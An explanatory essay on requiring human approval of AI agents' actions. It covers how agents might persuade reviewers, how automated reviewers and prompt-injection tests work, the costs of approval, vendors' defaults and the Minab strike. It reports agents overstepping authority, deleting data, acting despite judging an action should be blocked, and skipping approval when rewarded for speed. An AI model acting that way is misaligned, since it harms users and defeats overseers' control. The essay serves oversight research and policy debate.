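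### What the experiments say about approving a costly action

None of these experiments tested whether a professional would approve something irreversible in her own workplace. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues caution that the actions they measured required little of participants, who were also paid for their attention. A records manager who could lose her job over a mistake has more reason than those participants to resist persuasion, and more knowledge to help her do it.

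However, an action with high stakes for the hospital may demand little of the reviewer at the time. Approving the deletion takes one click and refusing it may mean an argument with the finance director, so approval may be more like signing a petition than the stakes suggest. In the petition experiments, the effect on signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. A reviewer who already wants the saving is similar, since she needs only a reason to go ahead.

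The agent may not need to be very persuasive either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people approving an agent's actions one at a time accepted 96 of the 238 that overreached (40%).

The evidence clearly supports the premise that current AI can change what people decide, at least when little is at stake for them. It doesn't show that AI can get a careful reviewer to approve any plan. Even in the quiz, where people had only their memory to rely on, they followed Claude to the wrong answer less than half the time.

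### Hiding the agent's explanation

The simplest defense is to hide the agent's words from whoever decides. In Anthropic's Claude Code, the automated reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's comments or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic says the agent could otherwise talk the reviewer into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier.

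Anthropic also tried showing the reviewer everything, and the reviewer did worse on the test set of agents overstepping their authority. The company says a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing. The test can't separate these two effects, and it added the files and web pages along with the agent's comments, so it is only modest evidence that the agent's words made the reviewer do worse.

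A version that also hid the user's messages, so that the reviewer saw only the actions, missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some that users had plainly asked for. The version Anthropic chose has a weakness too. If the agent cancels a job that the user never mentioned by name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

A human reviewer would lose much more. An AI model can work through a long script to see what it does, while the records manager would have the file list but wouldn't know why the agent chose those files. As a compromise, the hospital could first show her the list and some facts from the storage system, and have her record a provisional decision before she reads the agent's explanation. If she then changed her mind, she could write down which fact changed it, and somebody could check that fact before the deletion.

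### Fixed formats

A fixed format limits what the agent can say. The hospital could turn its standing list of questions about deletions into a form that the agent must complete for every plan, including when each folder was last written to. This makes selective emphasis harder because the agent can't skip questions. Ideally, software rather than the agent fills in the answers, as in the display that Hossain and colleagues tested, so the agent can't falsify them.

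An approval card works only if the reviewer reads it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes tests of a trustworthy card on a simulated reviewer that based its decisions on the agent's text whenever it could see any. The card gave this reviewer no protection unless the designers removed the agent's explanation. This result follows from the simulation's design, but tired people may behave much the same way when a friendly summary sits beside a table of technical details.

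Length limits also weaken persuasion. When Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues restricted the AI to short messages at human typing speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. It lost its advantage over the debaters, who had by then received extra coaching, but still moved opinions by nearly 10 points, about as much as they did. Listeners' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale, so the limits may also have reduced their understanding.

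The choice between a written plan and a conversation with the agent involves the same trade-off. In the 2025 study, talking with an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word AI-written message. A reviewer who can only read the plan is therefore harder to sway, but she can't ask the agent what the plan leaves out. She could check the backup log or ask the storage team instead, and go back to the agent only with questions that remain.

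### A second opinion

A colleague who hasn't talked with the agent can judge the plan afresh. But two people can miss the same flaw, just as AI critics can, and an argument that convinces one hospital employee will often convince another.

The risk is greater if the records manager briefs her colleague, since she will probably repeat the agent's reasons as her own. It is better to give the colleague the file list and a single question, such as whether anything depends on ARC2. A storage engineer could answer that without reading the plan, but would understand very little of it as a whole and might approve each folder without noticing that together the folders hold every spare copy of the archive.

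### A delay before approval

A waiting period is a good defense against pressure. If every irreversible deletion has to wait until the next day, the AI can't rush anyone by claiming that the contract renews at 5 p.m., though a real deadline may be missed. The wait also gives the records manager time to look things up.

A delay does much less to undo persuasion that has already worked. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect on opinions remained after a month. In the 2026 study of expert persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 over five to ten months. Neither study measured what remained after a day. The effect could take months to fade, and by then the records manager would also have forgotten most of what she had learned about the plan. The delay should therefore be long enough for a specific check, such as a call to the storage team, and she should reread the facts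 before deciding.

### A debate between two systems

In a debate, one AI argues for the plan and another argues against it, and the reviewer decides after hearing both. Debate is the most promising defense against selective emphasis, because the opponent has a reason to mention whatever the agent left out. It also removes less information than the other defenses.

In a debate, one side always argues for the wrong decision. In the quiz, honest advice from Claude raised people's scores by 12.2 points and deceptive advice lowered them by 15.1. If these effects added up, hearing both sides would leave people about 3 points worse off than hearing neither. They may not add up, because debaters can expose each other's errors. Debate improves decisions if exposing a false claim is easier than making one, but listeners who can't recognize false claims may not recognize a sound rebuttal either.

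After a debate, the reviewer may also know who argued better but still understand the archive poorly. The hospital could reduce this risk by limiting both sides to the same few claims and requiring them to cite a record for each one. For example, if either side claims that a program wrote to ARC2 last night and cites the backup log, the records manager can check the log in a minute.

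## What approval costs in time and usefulness

Checking a backup log, hearing a debate and waiting overnight all make the records manager harder to fool, but they also take time. The second objection to approval requirements is that they make agents much less useful. The reviewer has to put in work on each plan, and the agent may miss opportunities while it waits for her. She will also reject some good plans and make others worse. Some tasks move too fast, or run too long, for anyone to review them as they happen.

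### The reviewer's labor

Suppose a job takes the agent 200 actions, and the records manager spends 20 seconds on a permission prompt for each. The prompts add about 67 minutes to the job, compared with five minutes if she reviews a single plan instead.

Even one review limits how much time an agent can save. Suppose a person needs 60 minutes for a job that the agent does in three. Without review, the agent is 20 times as fast. A ten-minute review brings the total to 13 minutes and the gain down to 4.6 times:

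gain = person's time / (agent's time + review time)

A faster agent shortens only its own part of the total time. Even if the agent took no time at all, the overall speedup would be only 60/10, or six times.

| Review time for a 60-minute job | Gain if the agent takes 3 minutes | Gain if the agent takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 times | No limit |
| 2 minutes | 12 times | 30 times |
| 10 minutes | 4.6 times | 6 times |
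| 30 minutes | 1.8 times | 2 times |

Running many agents at once doesn't raise this limit. In an eight-hour day, the records manager can do eight such jobs herself or review 48, again six times as many. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same point about software, that as code takes less effort to produce, checking it becomes a larger share of the work unless checking also takes less effort.

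Reviewing plans faster would raise the limit but give less protection. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites research in which time pressure made people's over-reliance errors more serious but not more frequent.

Rejections add work. If the records manager rejected 39% of plans, the rate seen in Claude Code, and rejected revised plans just as often, each job would need 1.64 reviews on average, and the gain would fall from 4.6 times to about 3.1. This estimate overstates the loss, since rejecting a plan often saves the user from undoing the wrong work later.

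### Waiting

If the records manager is in meetings for two hours when the request arrives, the job takes 133 minutes, more than twice as long as a person would need. She still spends only ten minutes on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that on long tasks the agent pause, notify the reviewer by email or chat, and resume once the reviewer approves. This lets the records manager do other things in the meantime, but the job still has to wait for her approval.

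The delay therefore depends heavily on how often the AI has to stop. In *Superintelligence 15*, Grace noted that a daily check-in would barely slow an AI that did a vast number of tasks in between, while approving every decision about its internal resources could make it very slow. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, who started an agent at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left him three sets of code changes. A permission prompt at 10:15 could have left the agent idle for the rest of the night, whereas approving a plan before bed would have taken him only as long as reading it.

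For tasks that need a response within a fraction of a second, such as automated trading, people can only approve the rules in advance.

The cost of a delay depends on the task. If deleting duplicates would save the hospital $36,500 a year, waiting a day costs $100, which is very little to pay for a check on the backups. Waiting a day to respond to a break-in could cost far more. The hospital could let the agent disconnect a computer at once, since someone can reconnect it, but still require approval before the agent erases anything.

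### Good plans refused or made worse

More careful review can also stop more good work. In the supplier-invoice experiment, one screen led people to refuse more unsafe requests than any other screen did, but it also led them to refuse more harmless ones. In the experiment with flawed plans, people's edits made even the perfect plans worse.

Whether requiring approval is worthwhile depends on how common bad plans are. Suppose, as before, that a good plan gains the hospital 10 and a bad one loses 50, and that the records manager refuses 14.2% of good plans and 75.8% of bad ones, as people using that screen did. If one plan in ten is bad, her refusals prevent losses of about 3.8 per plan and give up gains of about 1.3. If one in a hundred is bad, they prevent losses of about 0.4 and give up gains of 1.4. Even without counting her time, she does more good than harm only if more than about 3.6%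 of plans are bad. Fewer gains are lost when the agent can revise a good plan and resubmit it, but requiring approval for everything can still easily do more harm than good.

### What the productivity figures show

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, reports that Team and Enterprise users who adopted its automated review ship about 25% more code changes. If these users are otherwise like those who kept manual prompts, each change takes them about 20% less time. But they may already have been more productive, and the number of changes doesn't measure their value.

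Vorwerck, writing for the same company, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. That figure covers all Claude Code use, so it isn't strictly comparable with the gain in output, but the gain looks small beside the drop in interruptions. Much of a developer's time probably goes to other things, including checking the finished code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes that checking AI output already takes a substantial share of developers' time and that agents give them more to supervise.

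### An early estimate of the labor

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried to work out how much human labor it would take to keep a learning agent from ever causing a disaster. They had agents learn three Atari games. For the first four and a half hours, a researcher watched every frame and blocked any move that would have led to an outcome they had defined as a catastrophe, such as the paddle getting too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. They then trained a classifier to imitate the researcher's decisions and take over.

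The agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, where the agent can die in more ways, the method cut deaths by a factor of 50 but did not eliminate them. An early version of the classifier failed after 16 million frames, when it didn't detect the danger in a corner of the screen where the agent had found it could die for extra points.

Saunders and colleagues estimated the labor with a formula:

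labor = time per decision × decisions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

In Pong, the human's time came to about 4.4 hours (0.8 seconds per observation × 166 observations per attempted catastrophe × 120 examples). Attempts were this frequent because the agent was untrained. After it learned to avoid catastrophes, it attempted one in about every 100,000 observations. At that rate, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of nonstop watching. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder game, the researchers estimated at least a year.

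Those totals no longer apply, because today's models don't need 120 examples to learn that deleting a database is dangerous. But the middle term still matters wherever a person must approve an agent's actions. As agents behave better, a person must read more harmless requests for each bad one she stops, so requiring approval for everything becomes less worthwhile.

### Asking only when it matters

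The main reply to the objection is that the agent doesn't have to ask about everything. If only one job in ten needs a ten-minute review, the average job takes four minutes instead of 13, and the gain rises from 4.6 times to 15 times. Before automated review was available, the Nuro engineer built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. For 200 actions, that person would get 20 prompts, which would take less than seven minutes to answer.

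Experienced users seem to want something similar. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 of them; 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones, and two wanted check-ins only when something risky or unexpected happened.

The usual reasons for an agent to ask for approval are an irreversible action, high stakes, a new situation, or the agent's own uncertainty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a rule that covers most of these. The agent asks if any one of three conditions holds: its estimated chance of success is too low, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a set budget. An agent that is certain about a deletion therefore still has to ask.

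DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, work out how sure an agent should be before it acts alone. It should ask whenever

chance of being right < 1 − (cost of asking / cost of an error)

If a review costs $10 of someone's time and an error costs $40, the agent should ask for approval when it is less than 75% sure its plan is right. If an error costs $100,000, it should ask unless it is at least 99.99% sure. No agent is likely to know its own reliability that precisely, so a fixed list of actions that always need approval is safer for actions where an error would be very costly.

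This rule assumes that the reviewer always gives the right answer. If she catches only some errors, the agent should divide the burden of asking by the share she catches. If an error is 100 times as bad as the burden of asking, a perfect reviewer is worth asking whenever the agent is less than 99% sure. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of errors, the rate at which testers refused dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, is worth asking only when the agent is less than about 93% sure. If an error is only four times as bad as the burden of asking, that reviewer is never worth asking.

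### When requests can become rare

Selective approval would be most useful if the agent could learn from each answer and ask less over time. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when this is safe. In their model, an agent faces a long series of situations, and in each one it can either act or ask a mentor, who shows it what she would do. The agent can't recover from a catastrophe, so performing well on average isn't enough. With a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps.

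They proved that in general the agent must either keep asking constantly or, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. There can be too many kinds of situation, each with its own right answer, for occasional questions to cover. Requests can become rare under these assumptions:

- The mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn from examples.
- An action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one.
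- The agent can tell how much a new situation differs from those it has already asked about.

The agent learns by asking a mentor questions at random times. Before acting, it checks whether the mentor took the same action in a similar situation, and if not, it asks. As the number of steps grows, the share on which it asks approaches zero, and so does the total extra risk compared with the mentor. If the mentor is careless, the agent may be just as careless.

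Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result to agents that must also do useful work. But the number of requests may fall very slowly. Leaving out constants, their upper limit on the share of steps with a request is

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. After a million steps, the limit is about 3% with one feature, 53% with ten and 93% with 100. Starting the agent with existing data could reduce this considerably. The researchers say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect way to detect unfamiliar situations.

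Suppose the hospital's records manager has approved deleting several folders of exact copies, and the agent then reaches ARC2, which holds the backups. If the agent compares folders only by their contents, ARC2 will look just like the others, and the agent will delete the backups without asking. It would recognize the difference only if it also compared what the folders are for.

### Letting the agent judge what is consequential

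Saunders and colleagues warned that a system that decides when to involve a person must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. Agents that make this decision themselves are far from meeting that standard.

AI models' confidence is a poor guide to when they should ask for approval. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as approving loans, and the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of cases. Some preferred to act alone when only slightly more than half their answers were right, while others usually asked even when 90% were right. Larger models weren't consistently more cautious. Training one model to calculate the expected costs made its choices about when to ask almost perfect, even on a type of decision it hadn't trained on, when it was told how accurate its predictions were. Without that information, it chose correctly about 84% of the time.

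Agents may also notice a problem too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of nearly identical tasks, one that the agent should carry out and one where it should refuse or ask. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both correctly in 59.5% of pairs, and 13 of the 17 did so in fewer than half. Some agents canceled a flight, found no suitable replacement, and only then reported the problem. Newer models may do better, but being good at completing tasks had little to do with knowing when to stop.

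Recognizing the danger may not be enough either. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, found that three open models could correctly judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it. When the researchers altered a model's internal state to push its judgment toward "block", its preference for the action changed at most 3.6% as much as when they targeted that preference directly.

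Training can teach an agent when to ask. In *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), an agent chooses whether to act or ask while a simulated overseer chooses whether to check. Both lose points for unsafe actions, and fewer points for asking and checking. On a small grid with patches of lava, they learned to avoid every hazard, and interventions fell from about half of steps to 28.2%. But the designers had already specified which actions were unsafe, and the overseer couldn't override an agent that didn't ask.

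Real training may also reward speed without penalizing every unsafe action. An agent then earns more reward by treating a consequential action as routine and skipping approval. The hospital should therefore keep its own list of actions that need approval and have software enforce it. The agent could request approval for other actions when it is unsure, but it could never skip approval for an action on the list.

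The records manager could also check a random sample of the actions that skipped review. At 20 seconds each, 100 actions would take her 33 minutes. But if one action in 1,000 was dangerous, the sample would include a dangerous action only about 10% of the time, so she would need many samples before she could trust the list.

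## Who presses to drop the requirement and who presses to keep it

Asking a person to approve only a few actions would remove most of the burden of approval, but people who find the requests tiresome can also stop answering them altogether. In his 2023 talk, Schulman predicted a lot of pressure to drop the requirement because it slows things down, and also pressure on regulators to demand human involvement where nobody needs it. His example was New York's subway, which he said still has conductors because their union lobbied for them. He could imagine every occupation asking the government to keep AI out of its work. He thought this was the most serious flaw in his proposal, because the public would lose many of AI's benefits.

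Events since then fit his prediction about speed much better than his prediction about regulators.

### Experienced users approve less

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyzed millions of interactions with the company's models. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

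Anthropic thinks people move from approving an agent's actions to supervising it as they gain experience. A beginner who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong. The company concluded that regulators should not require people to approve every action, because this would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It suggested that regulators ask instead whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

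This is plausible for many programmers, but the figures support it only weakly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found about four turns in a typical Claude Code session. If interruptions are independent, a 9% rate per turn means about 31% of such sessions contain at least one interruption, compared with 19% at the beginners' rate. In the other 69%, the user may have watched closely and found nothing wrong, or may not have been watching. The technology site The Decoder read the February figures as showing that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

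The reasons people gave for interrupting were also mostly about getting the work done. In the February study, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 14%, people already had enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but the categories don't show how many.

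Anthropic acknowledges other explanations. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Claude Code also started everyone on manual approval at the time, so users who changed their habits could only move away from it. Programmers can test an agent's code before releasing it, which makes supervision easier than in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

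Supervision also depends on how long the agent works and whether anyone can undo what it does. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which someone might well watch in full. About one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen that long. Even an attentive supervisor may be too late to stop a two-second deletion.

Irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, seem to be rare. They appeared to make up only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic sampled from its customers' own agents. At that rate, a job of 200 actions would include one or two. A person could use both methods, approving those actions in advance and supervising the rest. The estimate is rough, because an AI model classified the actions one at a time and could not see what the customer did with the results.

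In the same sample, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, which gives some reason for concern. Both figures are probably too high, since the model that classified the actions sometimes marked human involvement where there was none. Complex tasks have more steps, which makes approving each step less practical, and their mistakes are probably harder to spot.

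The best evidence that users still exercise control comes from the study of expertise, which covered about 400,000 sessions. On average, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. This fits the finding that users push back on plans far more than on permission prompts. But users can tell an agent what to build without reviewing its plan for building it. The records manager could make every planning decision by telling the agent to remove duplicates, and the agent could still decide that the backups were duplicates.

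By June 2026 many people had turned off approval prompts for at least some commands. A quarter of sessions began with permission checks off, and Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). About half of active command-line users had standing approval rules, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Some of these people may supervise their agents carefully, but their settings don't show whether they do.

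### Vendors change the default

When Anthropic introduced automated review in March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* called those permissions "purposefully conservative" and offered the new mode as an optional preview, recommended for isolated environments. On August 14, auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. In October, the company announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps on those plans. According to Anthropic's documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan.

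Claude Code also encourages people who still approve by hand to stop. When it asks permission to run a shell command, it can offer an option that approves the command and switches the whole session to automated review. Users who had chosen a different default may see a one-time prompt asking whether to change it.

In the February study, Anthropic called Claude's voluntary pauses an important kind of oversight. In 35% of them Claude offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. The current automated mode nudges Claude to keep working rather than pause for clarifying questions, unless the user's request depends on them. The automated reviewer can block a dangerous command, but it can't tell Claude which of two acceptable approaches the user would have preferred.

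Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and warns in its documentation against replacing human review of sensitive operations with automated review. Organizations with the settings for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records, still start in manual mode, so an American hospital might keep manual approval without doing anything. To follow the advice, everyone else has to switch modes or write a rule that forces a prompt for particular actions.

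OpenAI made a similar change to its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026, but as an option. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the new mode with 10,000 actions taken by agents inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may work without asking. Under manual approval, a person would have had to review the other 720. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them and denied seven. After four of the denials, the agent found a safer way to continue, and the other three requests went to a person.

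One motive for dropping the requirement was speed. Trębacz and colleagues write that a team of expert agents can't stop every few minutes to wait for permission to fetch a web page. They also argue that frequent requests make people less safe, because frustrated users turn off the enforced limits, write rules that allow too much, or approve commands they don't understand. This is the strongest argument for automated review, since the realistic alternative for many users is no review at all. It is a weaker argument against asking a person about three actions in 10,000, which would frustrate very few people.

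They acknowledge that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that an agent that deliberately hid its intentions could submit a request that looked harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. They hope agents will one day deserve the same permissions as employees. They place this in the "far future", which they note may mean late 2026.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says that the setting changes only how Codex handles actions that already need approval. Requests to let the agent operate other apps on the computer still go to the user. A practitioner's guide, *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (2026), shows that in May Codex still sent approval requests to the user by default. Anthropic went further than OpenAI had by then, because it changed its own default.

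The companies now compete over whose automated reviewer is safer. Anthropic paid an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to try to hijack each agent 720 times with planted instructions. No attempts succeeded against three Claude models under automated review, while 42 (5.83%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under Auto-review. OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time the results appeared. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so most of the difference came from the models, not the reviewers. Still, the rivalry gives vendors a reason to improve their safeguards.

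Some vendors have moved toward less approval, but Replit began requiring it for some database changes after its agent deleted Jason Lemkin's data. The company apparently decided that preventing another such accident mattered more than the convenience of skipping approval.

### The competitive argument

Schulman expected companies run by AI to work much faster than companies run by people. If he is right, a company that makes its agents wait for approval will lose business to one that doesn't. Managers at that company and its competitors may therefore drop the requirement even if they think it is wise.

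Vendors add to this pressure. In the February study, Anthropic described a "deployment overhang", meaning that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make a similar case, according to The Decoder. All three companies earn more when people use AI more. But Anthropic also had evidence from its own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Figures like these make it hard for a manager to defend an approval step that rarely catches anything.

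Whether a company gains from requiring approval depends on who pays for mistakes. Suppose approval costs the company $10 per job and prevents one $50,000 accident in every 1,000 jobs, which avoids $50 of damage per job on average. A company that pays for its own accidents should keep the requirement. If customers or patients bear nine tenths of the damage, approval saves the company only $5 per job, less than the $10 it costs, so the company gains by dropping it.

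Approval also looks wasteful when accidents are rare. A company that does 100 such jobs a year without approval still has about a 90% chance of avoiding an accident in any one year. In most years it will look cheaper than a more careful competitor, which may lose its customers before the less careful company has an accident.

Several things would weaken the pressure to drop approval. If companies had to pay for all the damage their agents cause, they would again have a reason to keep approval, although a small company might go bankrupt instead of paying. Insurers could charge more for agents that can take irreversible actions without a person's consent, so that careful companies benefit every year and not only after an accident. A law that binds every competitor would remove the advantage of skipping approval, at least within one country.

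Approval could also take much less time. If fewer than 1% of an agent's actions are irreversible, a company that requires approval only for those loses little speed, and its competitors gain little by skipping approval. This is probably the most practical answer for ordinary business. It depends on irreversible actions staying rare, but nearly half of the actions Anthropic sampled came from software engineering, where people can undo a great deal. An agent that buys goods or sends legal notices would have to ask far more often.

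Large customers can press to keep human approval. Administrators can turn off Claude Code's automated mode for their whole organization, and a hospital or bank that buys thousands of subscriptions can insist on that control. Other customers prefer automated review. Garner Health, a health care company, made it the default for all 550 of its employees.

### Approving targets in the Iran war

Schulman mentioned that armies might face the same incentives as companies. Their competitor is an enemy, and commanders may believe that waiting will lead to deaths. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 is the best-documented case of people approving targets that an AI system helped propose, although several of the most important facts are disputed.

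The American military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that combines satellite images, drone feeds and other intelligence and recommends targets. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets by importance and draft legal justifications for the strikes. If so, military lawyers could be reading a justification for each strike written by part of the system that recommended it.

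The war began on February 28. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, or about one every three minutes. An official who spent ten minutes on each of the first 1,000 targets would have needed 167 hours, nearly a week without sleep. Many people shared the work, but they had only days to assess and approve those targets, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. It also reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said humans kept the final authority over what to attack and when.

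On the first day, missiles destroyed an elementary school in the town of Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to nearly 200, and most of the dead were children. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and an American database still listed it as a military site.

The Pentagon had not released its investigation by late November. The most detailed account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), relies on unnamed officials who took part in the investigation. They said that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and that Maven had cut much of this work to several minutes. Some staff relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag outdated information. The military had also cut the command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and nobody from that team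 reviewed the site.

People had several earlier chances to catch the mistake. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) reports that an analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the targeting database. Others reviewed the same building several more times without updating the record.

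How much the AI contributed is in dispute. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials blamed the people who compile target lists. They thought the compound had probably been on such a list long before the war, and that human reviewers would have rechecked it in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. The officials involved in the investigation also blame the outdated record, but give much more weight to the rush and to reliance on Maven. These accounts can't be fully reconciled until the Pentagon publishes its findings, if it does.

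It is also unconfirmed who approved this target and what they checked. In March more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a human had verified it. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), the retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. President Trump said in June that he didn't think the United States was to blame, although a preliminary military review had reportedly concluded by early March that it probably was. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and said the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target.

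If the officials' account is right, the military had several layers of approval before it acted. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders could all have stopped the strike, but they were working from the same wrong record and were confident in it. Another reviewer with the same file would probably have approved the strike too. Someone who spent ten minutes searching online might not have, because the school had its own website.

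Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review each target is "exceedingly small", so mistakes will happen. Larry Lewis, who has advised the government on reducing civilian harm, argued that checking the results afterward matters more than whether a human or a machine decides. Such checks would help a military learn from its errors, but they can't reverse a missile strike, so they can't replace a check beforehand. After the attack on Minab, Palantir added a feature to Maven that looks for signs that the intelligence behind a target is wrong. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. This should help more than another human approval, if commanders allow time to act on what it finds.

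### What the law requires

Laws on human oversight often require only that someone be able to intervene, even though they sound as if they require approval. The best-known example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and policing. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, also lets them disregard or reverse the system's output and stop the system with a button or something similar.

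None of this requires the system to wait for approval. A company could let an AI reject job applicants on its own, as long as a competent person could overrule it or turn it off. The hospital's storage agent probably wouldn't even count as high-risk.

Article 14 does require approval before action in one case. When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, nobody may act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt where the rule is disproportionate under European or national law, even though a false match in these fields could lead to someone losing their freedom.

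These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but in June the EU postponed them. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into other products. Pala (2026), in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, reports that industry and member states had worried that neither companies nor regulators would be ready. The European Commission said it needed time to finish the technical standards, while TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* cites reports that American and European technology companies had lobbied for easier rules. The delay didn't satisfy critics who think the law is too demanding. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and complained that the EU had only given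 itself more time.

Some narrower American rules do put a person before the action.

| Rule | What it requires | Must a person approve first? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most high-risk systems | A person can overrule or stop the system | No |
| EU AI Act, remote biometric identification | Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Yes, with exceptions |
| California's SB 1120, on health insurance (in force since 2025) | A licensed clinician makes any decision to deny, delay or change care on medical grounds | Yes, but an AI may approve care alone |
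| Illinois's law on AI in therapy (2025) | A licensed professional reviews and approves any treatment plan an AI writes | Yes |
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons (2023 version) | Commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Not necessarily |

California's insurance law is a good model for selective approval. It requires a human only for refusals, because wrongly refusing a scan could harm a patient much more than the expense of an unnecessary scan would harm an insurer. The Pentagon's wording is much looser: a commander could satisfy it by approving each target, or perhaps by approving the area and conditions in which a weapon may choose its own targets.

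Schulman's prediction about regulators has only partly come true. In Europe, those pressing for delay succeeded. In California, a federation of labor unions sponsored a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or fire workers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. Schulman had listed firing someone among the actions that should need approval, though a union asking for a human in the process sounds like the case of the subway conductors.

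The Illinois law comes closer to what he feared. It requires a professional to approve every AI-written treatment plan, even routine ones, and it protects therapists' work as well as patients' safety. Whether it goes too far depends on how often those plans are harmful and how many harmful ones a busy therapist would notice.
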